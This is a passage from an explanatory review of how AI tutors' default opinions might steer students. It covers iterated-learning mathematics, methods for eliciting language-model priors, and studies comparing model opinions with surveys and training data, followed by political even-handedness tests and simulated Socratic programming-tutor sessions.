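A chatbot may not sample this way, and might instead give the answer it finds most probable. Griffiths and Kalish also analysed learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis, and found that the outcome then depends on how good the data are. In the example, an observation pointing to B still leaves A ahead at 0.57, so everyone adopts A, which exaggerates the 80% prior. If the prior on A were 0.6 or 0.7, each learner would ignore it and follow her observation. Since a quarter of the observations mislead in either direction, the chain would then spend half its time on each hypothesis in the long run.

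Some real learners behave much like ideal Bayesians, although they are not. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites an experiment in which people learned a relationship between two quantities from one another. They converged on rising straight lines within four generations, whatever the first person saw. The paper also cites work that found the same kind of convergence in non-Bayesian learners that reduce error in small steps, much as language models do in training.

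### When evidence overcomes the prior

The learners in the chain lose track of the truth because they get their data from one another. In another case, a single tutor has the same prior of 0.8 on A, but a student keeps bringing it observations from the world, and the tutor remembers them all.

This case is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B. For independent observations, Bayes's rule becomes addition:

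new log-odds = old log-odds + ln [*P*(*d* | A) / *P*(*d* | B)]

The tutor's log-odds for A start at ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. An observation pointing to B subtracts ln 3 = 1.10, and one pointing to A adds the same amount. Since B is true, three quarters of the observations point to B, and the log-odds fall by 0.55 per observation on average. After three observations they average slightly below zero. After ten they average −4.1, which corresponds to a probability of under 2% for A. In about 8% of dialogues, the tutor will by chance still favour A after ten observations, but more observations would correct this too.

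The table compares this tutor with several alternatives. In every row, B is true and the prior on A is 0.8. Each number is the chance that a tutor or learner who samples from the posterior picks A.

| Source of the data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One observation from the previous learner | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ten observations from the previous learner | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
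| One new observation from the world, with no memory of earlier ones | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| One new observation from the world, with all earlier ones remembered | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The tutor with no memory never gets past 0.66, although it receives true information about the world in every round. Chatbots are partly like this. A model can use everything in the current conversation, but it starts the next one from the prior again unless the product carries something over. A student who mentions one observation in a new chat every evening may therefore find that the tutor never builds on the earlier ones.

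Passing on ten observations instead of one slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Chazelle and Wang (2016) showed in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that the original hypothesis can survive indefinitely, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, if the amount of data each learner receives grows logarithmically with her place in the chain. The data still come only from the previous learner, so the chain can preserve the first teacher's hypothesis but can't correct it.

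The world can also influence a chain of learners directly. In *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, Perfors and Navarro (2011) dropped the assumption that the things people talk about carry no information about which language is right. The chain then settles near a distribution that depends on the world as well as on the prior. To test this, they had people in chains of 20 learn made-up words for 36 squares of different sizes and shades and pass the words on. The words came to mark size when the squares fell into small ones and large ones, and shade when they fell into dark ones and light ones. These results agree with the mathematics, though the experiment had only two chains per condition.

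In the log-odds formula, a tutor that updates correctly ends up with its prior plus the sum of the evidence. If everything in the exchange is equally probable under both hypotheses, every term in that sum is zero, so the tutor's view doesn't change and only the student's can. Drift toward the prior therefore requires that the exchange add no outside evidence, or too little to outweigh the prior.

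By this standard, a student who times a pendulum's swing and reports the result is much safer than one who argues about the minimum wage without a study or a figure. What a student already knows also counts as outside evidence if she tells the tutor. The student whose aunt got a raise had one observation about the minimum wage, and an open question would have led her to mention it. The question "So does the policy help the poor?" leads her to answer yes or no, which mostly repeats what the tutor has just suggested.

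All of this assumes that the tutor updates its beliefs on the evidence. Language models did so fairly well in Gupta and colleagues' coin-flipping experiments, but an anecdote about an aunt is harder to weigh than a coin flip. A tutor could also err by believing every anecdote.

### A tutor and a student with different priors

Iterated learning is an imperfect model of tutoring, mainly because Griffiths and Kalish give every learner the same prior. A tutor and a student usually have different priors, and without that difference the student could not drift toward the tutor's.

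The simulations in *When extremists win* show that this assumption matters. When learners in a chain have different priors, those with the most extreme biases systematically distort the result. One can also work out a small case by hand. Suppose a tutor with a prior of 0.8 on A takes turns with a student whose prior is 0.3. On each turn, they start from their original prior, see one observation that the other produced, and sample a hypothesis. They never come to agree, and in the long run the tutor picks A 73% of the time and the student 39% of the time. The tutor's influence raises the student's rate by only 9 percentage points, and the student's influence lowers the tutor's by 7.

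No real tutor and student would forget everything between turns. The tutor's turns are also mostly questions, and it isn't obvious how a question can be evidence. By Bayes's rule, a leading question should move the student toward A only if the tutor would be more likely to ask it if A were true than if A were false. This condition may hold. If economists' research has shaped the tutor's prior, the direction of its questions is some evidence of what the research found, and the student could reasonably move toward A. But she should do so only after the first leading question, because the second and third come from the same prior and give her no further evidence about the world.

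If the student treats each of the tutor's questions as a separate observation that is 75% reliable, her probability for A rises from 0.30 to 0.56, then 0.79, then 0.92 over three questions. She is then more confident than the tutor, which was only 80% sure. Counting one source several times in this way is a plausible explanation of how the tutor's questions could shape the student's beliefs, but only experiments can show whether people infer answers from questions this way.

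### Reading a prior off a chain

The responses in a chain of learners eventually reflect the learners' prior instead of the chain's starting point, so psychologists have used such chains to measure what people expect before they see any evidence. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applied this method to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

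In one task, Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 the age of a randomly chosen man and asked how long he would live. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again, forming a chain of predictions. They ran 100 chains for 12 rounds each and used the final predictions to estimate GPT-4's prior on how long men live. They used the same method for other quantities, including the running times of films, the reigns of pharaohs and the strength of causes. Some chains settled within two rounds, while others took up to eleven.

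The results mostly resembled those psychologists had obtained from people, although Zhu and Griffiths often had to compare them by eye, from published graphs. An exception was the length of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate, probably because they have modern lifespans in mind. GPT-4 came closer to the truth.

Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether the priors they had found could predict GPT-4's other judgements, and the results modestly support the method. For causes that make an effect more likely, the estimated prior predicted GPT-4's answers somewhat better than the assumption that all strengths were equally probable, with a typical error of 0.19 against 0.21. For causes that prevent an effect, the estimated prior did slightly worse, with a typical error of 0.27 against 0.26.

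They then turned to questions that are hard to ask a model directly because it tends to decline to speculate. GPT-4's median date was 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars. These figures are now of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old, but they show that a model can have a default answer to a question it tends to decline.

The method works only if the model samples from a posterior, as the learners in the proof do. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) showed how it can fail otherwise, using a task in which Zhu and Griffiths had told GPT-4 how many of 10 coin flips came up heads and asked it to predict the number in 100 more. A program then simulated 10 new flips at the predicted rate and repeated the question. GPT-4's chains ended mostly near 0% or 100% heads, as if the model expected coins to be completely biased.

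Cui and Yu considered a model with no prior, which always repeats the proportion it has just seen. Given 7 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 70 in 100. The next 10 simulated flips may then give 6 heads, or 8, and the number keeps changing from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10. It then stays there, because the model predicts only tails or only heads, and the next flips are simulated from that prediction. Nearly every chain ends at one of these extremes, but it would be a mistake to interpret this as a prior, since the model has none.

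Their remedy is to start the chains from different values. If a model samples from a posterior, the end result should be the same from every start. If it only copies proportions, a chain that starts with 7 heads should finish at all heads 70% of the time, and one that starts with 2 heads 20% of the time. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, followed the second pattern. Two Claude models gave the same result from every start, centred on a fair coin. GPT-4o always ended at 100% heads, but Cui and Yu traced this to its tendency to avoid predicting zero heads and don't think it reflects a prior that favours such coins. On the lifespan task, each model they tested converged to much the same distribution from every start.

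Cui and Yu tested six models on only two tasks, and GPT-4 was not among them, so their results give a reason to doubt the coin result but don't show that it was wrong. If the outcome depends on the starting point, the model isn't sampling as the proof requires. Finding no such dependence doesn't confirm that it is, because the model might still be using some fixed rule.

*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) builds on the method by using language models as a step in a similar repeated sampling procedure. According to the paper, this procedure may need many rounds to converge.

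The same check would be useful for tutoring. Suppose a hundred students each talk to a chatbot about the minimum wage, and nearly all end up firmly on one side or the other. The chatbot's prior could cause this, but it could also happen if the chatbot favors neither side and builds on whatever each student says first. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing students who began with opposite opinions. If the prior is responsible, both groups should move toward the same answer.

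## Studies comparing model opinions with training data and with people

The claim that a chatbot leads students toward default answers from its training assumes that it has default answers and that they come from its training. Chains of predictions like those Zhu and Griffiths ran reveal a model's defaults indirectly. Most researchers instead ask the model questions directly from opinion polls, so that they can compare its answers with those of thousands of people. It is harder to show that the training data produced a model's answers, because researchers have to examine the training documents and few developers publish them.

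### Comparing models with survey respondents

For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer and compared these probabilities with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats and people over 65.

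Their measure of opinion alignment, or similarity between two sets of answers, takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all". They therefore use the Wasserstein distance (WD), the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by two options, for example, adds 0.2. With *N* options the distance is at most *N* − 1, so the alignment on one question is

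alignment = 1 − WD / (*N* − 1)

and the overall score is the average over all questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose that 40% of people choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. A model that assigns 100% to the first option, the most popular answer, scores 0.67, while a model that assigns 25% to every option scores 0.83. A model can therefore score high without favoring any answer. This may be why the small, weak model ada scored higher than the other eight models with every political and income group in Santurkar and colleagues' results.

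All 60 groups matched the US public better than any of the nine models did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

The opinions of models that had only pre-training were closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes. The opinions of OpenAI's models further trained on human feedback were closest to those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. One of these models, text-davinci-003, had a similarity score of 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with people who called themselves very conservative, while the base model davinci scored 0.77 with both. OpenAI's human raters were mostly young and college-educated, which fits this pattern, but Santurkar and colleagues say they can't show that the raters caused it. AI21's model trained on human feedback still resembled the base models, so such training doesn't always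 have this effect.

The training also seems to have made the answers more extreme. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 99%. It assigned nearly all the probability to approving of Joe Biden, although real Democrats were divided. For a tutor, this could matter more than the political direction of the answers. If a model updated by Bayes's rule, overturning a prior of 99% would require more than three times as much contrary evidence as overturning a prior of 80%.

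A model's default on a particular question can also differ from its general leaning. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to liberals on most topics but matched conservatives on religion. All nine models are now obsolete, so the study is mainly useful for its method.

### Differences by country, language and period

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) applied the same formula to 144 questions from the World Values Survey, whose latest round covers 66 countries. The study tested eight models, including GPT-5, by asking each to write a percentage for every answer option instead of reading the probabilities from the model's raw scores. This works with models whose raw scores are not public, but a model may estimate how people would answer instead of giving its own default. The results are therefore weaker evidence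 about priors than Santurkar and colleagues' probabilities.

GPT-5 had the highest average alignment across countries, at 0.86. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 with the United States, 0.89 with Chile and 0.79 with both Egypt and Myanmar. Some countries are easier to match because their people answer much like the world as a whole. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues also scored each country against the average of all countries. Relative to that baseline, DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as expected, some other rich countries better, and most countries worse, including Chile despite its high score.

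DeepSeek-R1's answers were not especially close to Chinese opinion, and its best and worst matches were with much the same countries as GPT-4's. A model's default opinions may therefore depend less on its developer's country than on text that developers everywhere use.

Asking in a country's main language instead of English also brought the answers closer to that country's opinions in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The average score for China rose from 0.81 to 0.84, and the average for Germany rose from 0.84 to 0.86, though GPT-5's score for Germany didn't improve. These changes are small, but they suggest that the same tutor may have somewhat different defaults for students who write in different languages.

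Training text differs by language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. If a model learned Uyghur from this data, a large share of its Uyghur training text would have been official opinion.

Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with the last three rounds of the survey, using 75 questions asked in all three. For the countries that each model matched reasonably well, its answers were closest to the most recent round. Liu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, that recent text is easier to find online and that the people who rate models' answers have present-day views. Either would explain the result, and we can't separate the two with a survey.

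### Supreme Court cases and training documents

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compares the opinions of models with those of people and those in training documents. It uses a survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. For each case, between 1,500 and 2,158 people said whether they agreed with the Court. In one case, the Court sided with churches that objected to limits on gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. Of those surveyed, 53.6% agreed with the ruling, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

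Eight models answered the same questions. Xu and colleagues worded the prompt in three ways, listed the options in two orders, and collected five answers to each version. The share of these 30 answers that supported the Court's decision is an estimate of the model's prior.

They then estimated how far the training documents supported each decision, using five public corpora (collections of training text): Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and the Pile. They searched for keywords and the names of the parties. For *Baze v. Rees*, about execution by lethal injection, the search returned 206 documents from Dolma. Another language model, Llama-3-70B, rated each document from 1, strongly against the decision, to 5, strongly in favour, or marked it as unrelated. Xu and colleagues turned the average rating for each case into a probability of support, which they could compare with the figures for the models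 and the people.

They measured alignment by Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Two versions of OLMo, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, were the only models whose exact pre-training corpus was available. The correlation with that corpus, Dolma, was 0.63 for OLMo-instruct and 0.57 for OLMo-sft. A correlation of 0.63 means the documents statistically account for about 40% of the variation in the model's answers from case to case. With only 32 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is about 0.36 to 0.80.

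Correlation does not measure the overall level of support. If a model supported every decision 20 percentage points more often than the documents did, the correlation would still be perfect. The result shows that OLMo tended to favour the decisions that its training documents favoured, but not that it favoured them to the same degree.

All the models except BLOOMZ and T0 correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR. Most did not correlate significantly with any group of people.

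### Why the Williams test is needed

These results alone don't show that the models were closer to the corpora than to people, because that conclusion requires a test of the difference between the correlations. With 32 cases, a correlation of 0.36 is statistically significant and one of 0.34 is not, even though the difference between them is too small to be meaningful.

The usual test for a difference between two correlations assumes that they come from separate data. Here both correlations use the same model's answers to the same 32 questions. If the corpus and the public also agree with each other, a chance change in the model's answers will move both correlations in the same direction, so a smaller gap between them is meaningful. The Williams test takes this into account. Let *r*₁ be the model's correlation with the corpus, *r*₂ its correlation with the public, *r*₁₂ the correlation between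 the corpus and the public, and *n* the number of cases. The test statistic is

*t* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) √[(*n* − 1)(1 + *r*₁₂) / (2*K*(*n* − 1)/(*n* − 3) + ¼(*r*₁ + *r*₂)²(1 − *r*₁₂)³)]

where *K* = 1 − *r*₁² − *r*₂² − *r*₁₂² + 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂. With 32 cases, the gap is significant at the 5% level if *t* is above about 2.05.

Suppose a model's correlation with its corpus is 0.63. Its correlation with the public must be below about 0.27 to be significantly lower if the corpus and the public correlate at 0.3, but only below about 0.50 if they correlate at 0.9.

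By this test, GPT-4o and both OLMo models were significantly closer to Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than to the human groups. Llama-3-70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, which approximates its training data, and 0.48 with Democrats. The difference was not significant, so it is unclear which the model resembled more. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public as a whole, and the test showed only that it was closer to the public than to the Court's own votes. BLOOMZ, which was trained on many languages, did not correlate significantly with its corpora. Xu and colleagues suspect that non-English text influenced its answers.

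The GPT-4o result limits what one can conclude about OLMo. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, so nobody can attribute the match between its answers and Dolma to training on Dolma. The three corpora also correlate highly with one another. OLMo may therefore reflect the balance of opinion on the web in general, and there is no clear sign that it reflects its own corpus more than a similar one.

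A second difficulty is that a language model rated the documents. If language models tend to rate documents as supporting the side their own answers favour, the ratings will correlate with the models' answers whatever the documents contain. Xu and colleagues compared the ratings with a person's and found a rank correlation of 0.68, on 80 documents according to the main text and 60 according to the appendix. On a smaller set, two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.76. The ratings are therefore reasonable, but this check would not necessarily reveal a shared political tilt.

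Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between OLMo's answers and its post-training data. One collection of that data contained relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and the other for only 10. With 10 cases, a correlation has to exceed 0.632 to be significant, so even the 0.63 they found for Dolma would not have been significant. The result is too weak to rule out an influence from post-training.

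### Political content in three models' training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined broader political questions. In the 2026 revision, they compared Olmo 3 with Falcon 2, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. They chose these models because their training datasets are public and do not overlap.

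The researchers drew a random sample of about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models then classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most were neutral, and on average 5.4% of the pre-training documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents leaned left or right.

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, but the highest ratios were all in Olmo 3's post-training data. One part of that data is for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, and the other is for direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of replies with one marked as better. The correlations in the table compare each dataset with the model's answers on eight policy issues.

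| Training data | Model | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3, main pre-training | Olmo 3 base | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3, later pre-training | Olmo 3 base | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb, pre-training | Falcon 2 | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile, pre-training | Pythia | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| SFT examples, post-training | Olmo 3 after SFT | 6.28 | 0.96 |
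| DPO examples, post-training | Olmo 3 after DPO, and the final Instruct version | 4.46 | 0.93 for each |

The ratios may be too low, because the two classifiers together recognized 75% of the right-leaning articles in a test set of news articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, labelling most of the others neutral. Ceron and colleagues also checked the direction of the imbalance without relying on a classifier alone. Among documents from 94 popular US news outlets, between 80% and 86% came from outlets they had labelled as left-leaning. But 74 of the 94 outlets had that label, so some imbalance would be expected.

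The classification records only which side a text favours, so a left-leaning majority does not mean that the documents are wrong. Left-leaning documents more often covered affordable housing and gender equality, while right-leaning ones more often covered taxation, markets and gun laws. A tutor might learn from this which subjects usually come up in an argument, which could influence its questions even if it answered a survey neutrally.

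### The correlation of 0.88

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' stances, meaning their consistent support for or opposition to a position, using 239 statements from online tools that help European voters choose a party. One statement was that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They presented each statement in 72 versions, some negated or reversed, and collected 30 answers to each version. A stance of 1 means the model always supported the policy, −1 that it always opposed it, and 0 that it had no consistent view.

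They calculated a similar score for the documents by subtracting the number opposed to a policy from the number in favour and dividing the result by the total of both. In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.59. For stricter limits on migration, 234 documents were in favour and 280 were opposed, which gives −0.09.

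Across the eight issues, the correlation between the documents' scores and the models' averaged 0.88 over the seven model-dataset pairs in the table. Five of those pairs involve versions of Olmo 3, and counting each model family once lowers the average to about 0.82. Pythia's correlation, the weakest, has a wide confidence interval (−0.09 to 0.93), partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

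The eight issues are also not independent data points. Support for four of them, such as welfare and environmental protection, counts as left-wing, while support for the other four, such as free markets and limits on migration, counts as right-wing. If a model and a corpus both lean left, both will tend to score high on the first four issues and low on the others. That alone produces a strong correlation, even if the model's scores within each set of four are unrelated to the corpus's scores.

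Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the models learned more than a general left-wing leaning. A model with only that leaning should have agreed with Democrats about the Supreme Court cases, but most of their models' opinions did not correlate significantly with those of Democrats. Those models matched the documents on particular cases better than they matched either party.

As in Xu and colleagues' study, the corpora are too similar to show whether a model reflects its own corpus. Ceron and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.96 among the four pre-training datasets, and 0.997 between RefinedWeb and the Pile, so Falcon 2 would probably have matched the Pile about as well as it matched RefinedWeb. Ceron and colleagues conclude that different ways of selecting web text preserve its general political direction, though they found significant differences in the strength of that direction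 on foreign policy and free markets.

### Pre-training and post-training

Olmo 3 was the only one of the three families with data and models available from every training stage. Its base model leaned the same way as the later versions on each issue, which suggests that pre-training set the direction. But its answers were less consistent, and its stance was not statistically significant on two of the eight issues.

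Post-training might have made the stances stronger. The SFT examples had a significantly stronger stance than the pre-training data on five of the eight issues, and the DPO examples did on three. Both datasets lean in the same direction as the pre-training data. One can't tell from the finished model how much each stage contributed, or whether post-training mainly taught the model to answer survey questions clearly.

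Santurkar and colleagues found a larger change than Ceron and colleagues did: OpenAI's models trained with human feedback resembled different groups of people than the base models did. The two findings are compatible because Ceron and colleagues studied a model whose post-training favored the same opinions as its pre-training, and other developers may use examples that favor different ones. A developer can also train a model to avoid taking sides.

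### From correlation to cause

Showing that training data causes a model's opinions requires changing the data and seeing whether the opinions change. Researchers have done this through continued pre-training. They train one copy of a finished model further on left-leaning text and another on right-leaning text, then ask both the same questions. Because the copies started out identical, a consistent difference between their answers must come from the added text.

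Xu and colleagues cite two studies of this kind, by Feng and colleagues (2023) and by Chalkidis and Brandl (2024). According to Ceron and colleagues, research has shown that steering models in this and other ways can slightly change their political leaning. They also cite work in which steering a model in one language affected its political answers in others.

These experiments establish that training text can influence a model's opinions, which correlations alone can't do. They don't show how much of a finished model's opinion comes from its original training, because the added text is small and comes after the model has learned from a far larger collection. Training several models from the beginning on different mixtures of opinion would be a better test, but it is expensive.

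Outside researchers can't run even correlational studies on the leading chatbots, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their training data. The versions of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia that Ceron and colleagues tested are all small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The companies behind the leading chatbots probably use much of the same web text, but they also add private data and do far more post-training, so their models' political behaviour has to be measured directly.

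### Political even-handedness in current models

Surveys are a questionable way to measure a model's opinions, because the result can depend on how the questions are asked. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) gave the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, varying the instructions, the language, the order of the options and other details in 300 combinations. On average, most of the models scored as left-wing and libertarian, but the instructions, language and answer format strongly affected their scores. Liu and colleagues' results were more stable, since a model's scores across countries hardly changed when they shuffled the options. A model's rough position may therefore be easier to establish than its answer to a particular question.

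Students also don't usually ask a tutor to choose between A and B. Developers have begun to test models with more realistic requests. In November 2025, Anthropic published an automated version of its "Paired Prompts" test, which gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. For example, one might ask for an essay in favour of raising the minimum wage and the other for an essay against it. A model does well if its two responses show equal effort and quality. The test also records whether the model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

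*Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*, a news report, gives Anthropic's even-handedness scores as 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic graded the answers with its own Claude models and, as a check, had GPT-5 grade the answers to 250 of the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed most about Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on which model did the grading. GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair of replies as even-handed when one was polite but didn't do what the user had asked.

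OpenAI has its own test, which uses open-ended prompts meant to resemble real conversations. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), OpenAI said that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its earlier models. Axios also quotes Anthropic's admission that political bias has no agreed definition. Both companies had reason to want good results, because the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI" at the time (Fortune, 2025). Both have since released newer models.

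The more recent *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), from the model's developer, Writer, has a similar weakness. Writer says that the model presented both sides on 80% of controversial questions in a Washington Post test, and that every other model in its comparison leaned further left. It also says that the model's handling of political topics varied by language.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) proposes stricter measures for detecting bias that a reader might not notice in a single reply. It pairs subjects with similar roles on opposite political sides, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and asks a model to argue for and against each. One measure compares the tone of the replies, and another compares their substance. For example, a model could write helpful essays against both socialism and capitalism but use much harsher language about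 one of them.

These even-handedness tests show what a model does when someone requests a particular side, which students usually don't do with a tutor. A model that can write equally good essays for and against the minimum wage might still begin nearly every conversation by asking about the employer's costs. None of the tests measures this, but one could do so by sending a model many matched messages from students and counting which considerations its questions raise.

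### Asking a second chatbot

*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt how much a second opinion from another company's chatbot would help a student who suspects her tutor of bias. The researchers asked 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Meta to invent multiple-choice questions about things that don't exist and to mark one option as correct. One question asked which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", and the option marked correct was the neutrino and the neutron. Each model then answered all 13 models' questions in new conversations.

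The questions are about imaginary concepts, so there are no facts to know. Random guessing would pick the marked option 25% of the time. When the models answered instead of refusing, they chose it 54% of the time on average. In a second version, the model that invented the concept first wrote a paragraph about it and based the question on that paragraph. The answering models never saw the paragraph, but they chose the marked option 86% of the time.

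Some of this agreement comes from clues in the questions. In the second version, the marked option was often the longest. Zhou and colleagues answered 340 questions themselves and chose the marked option 35% of the time in the first version and 55% in the second. Both rates are better than chance but well below the models' rates, so clues that people can notice explain only part of the agreement. The models also agreed to a similar extent when they answered without a list of options.

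Pre-training may explain much of the rest. The base version of Mistral 7B shared the other models' invented answers, but GPT-NeoX 20B, an older and larger model, did not. The 13 main models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may be better at recognizing invented concepts.

If chatbots share their errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose two chatbots each answer a type of yes/no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If instead they give the same answer in half of all cases because both learned it from the same text, and answer independently in the rest, they are right only 86% of the time when they agree. That is little better than the 80% for one chatbot alone.

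A second chatbot could still help the student if she asked it for the best case against the first tutor's answer. Models that do well on paired prompts can argue for either side when asked, so she would probably learn more this way than by asking whether the answer was right.

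## Simulated tutoring sessions

Researchers have to observe a model as it tutors to find out whether its default opinions affect the questions it asks. Most simulate the student with a language model or script so that they can control what the student does. Programming is a convenient subject because many problems have several correct solutions, and it is often clear which one a question points to.

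Cen and Sonkar built MUSE from 150 problems of the kind software companies ask in job interviews. In one, Two Sum, a program must find the positions of the two numbers in a list that add up to a target. If the list is 3, 8, 5, 11 and the target is 16, the answer is the last two positions.

The simplest method, brute force, tries every pair. A faster method sorts the list and works inward from both ends, moving past the smallest number if the sum is too low and past the largest if it is too high. The fastest method goes through the list once and stores each number in a hash map, a structure that allows almost instant lookups. When it reaches 11, it looks up 5 in the map and finds it. With 10,000 numbers, brute force may check about 50 million pairs, while the hash map needs at most 10,000 lookups.

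Cen and Sonkar collected three solutions to each problem and labelled them brute-force, suboptimal and optimal, based on how quickly their running time grows with input size.

### How the sessions worked

The tutors were four models that anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 4 12B. Their instructions were to act as a Socratic programming tutor, ask exactly one leading question, and neither provide code nor name the algorithm in the first response.

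Every session followed the same script, and the tutor's replies could not change the student's method. The student asked for help with a problem, then described an idea in one sentence, and then handed in a finished solution. The tutor replied after each of these three turns.

In half the sessions, the tutor wrote its own first reply, which Cen and Sonkar call a direct opening. In the other half, the first reply was always "What's your current approach to the problem?" The student's idea was sound in half the sessions and mistaken in the rest. If a direct opening pointed to one method, the student always pursued a different one. GPT-OSS also classified each reply as either leading toward one of the three solutions or giving general advice that would suit several.

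### The first question

Depending on the model, the tutors pointed to brute force in 22.2 to 32.1% of their direct openings and to the optimal solution in only 13.0 to 19.4%. They often gave general advice without committing to a method, as Llama did in 53.9% of its openings and GPT-OSS in 30.0%.

These openings are the best evidence in MUSE that tutors have default questions, because the tutor had seen only the problem statement. But the preference for brute force is moderate. Llama pointed to a particular method in 46.1% of its openings, and slightly less than half of those (22.2% of all openings) pointed to brute force. With no preference among the three methods, that share would be a third.

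A tutor's default question may also differ from its default answer. If asked to solve Two Sum rather than teach it, these models would probably write the hash-map version, the standard good solution. A tutor that would write this fast program but begins by asking about the slow one habitually explains things in a certain order, which isn't quite the same as leading students toward its own answer. Testing whether a tutor's questions reflect its prior would require measuring both its questions and its answers, and MUSE measures only the questions.

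Cen and Sonkar suggest two possible reasons for the brute-force openings. Brute force may be an easier place to start an explanation, or it may be more common in the programming text that models learn from. They tested neither, but someone could do so with Olmo 3, whose training data is public, by counting how often each method appears in the documents about each problem. If training data is the cause, the tutor's openings should vary with these counts from problem to problem. In Xu and colleagues' study, the models' opinions varied in a similar way with the documents on Supreme Court cases.

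### Whether the tutor follows the student

In MUSE's sessions, the student describes an idea before the tutor's second reply. The first of MUSE's two measures, the Solution Support Rate, is the share of sessions in which that reply leads the student toward their own method or gives general advice.

| Tutor | Sound idea, direct opening | Sound idea, tutor asks first | Mistaken idea, direct opening | Mistaken idea, tutor asks first |
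|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Llama | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Gemma | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

After a direct opening, each of the four tutors supported a student with a sound idea at most half the time. The share of replies that built on the student's method may be even lower, because general advice counts as support.

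Starting by asking for the student's approach raised support for sound ideas by 12 to 20 percentage points in three of the four tutors. Llama's support for sound ideas hardly changed, but its support for mistaken ones fell by 13 points. With 150 sessions per condition, chance alone could produce a difference of about 11 points, so the improvement is clear for GPT-OSS and less certain for Qwen and Gemma.

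The design of the experiment could also account for much of the improvement. A hypothetical tutor that ignores the student completely would still score higher by asking first. In 30% of sessions it gives only general advice, as GPT-OSS did in its openings, and in the other 70% it picks a method and leads toward it throughout. After a direct opening, the student always pursues a different method from the tutor's, so only the general advice counts as support and the tutor scores 0.30. When the tutor asks first, the student doesn't yet know which method to avoid. If the student's method then matches the tutor's by chance a third of the time, the tutor scores 0.30 + 0.70 × ⅓ = 0.53.

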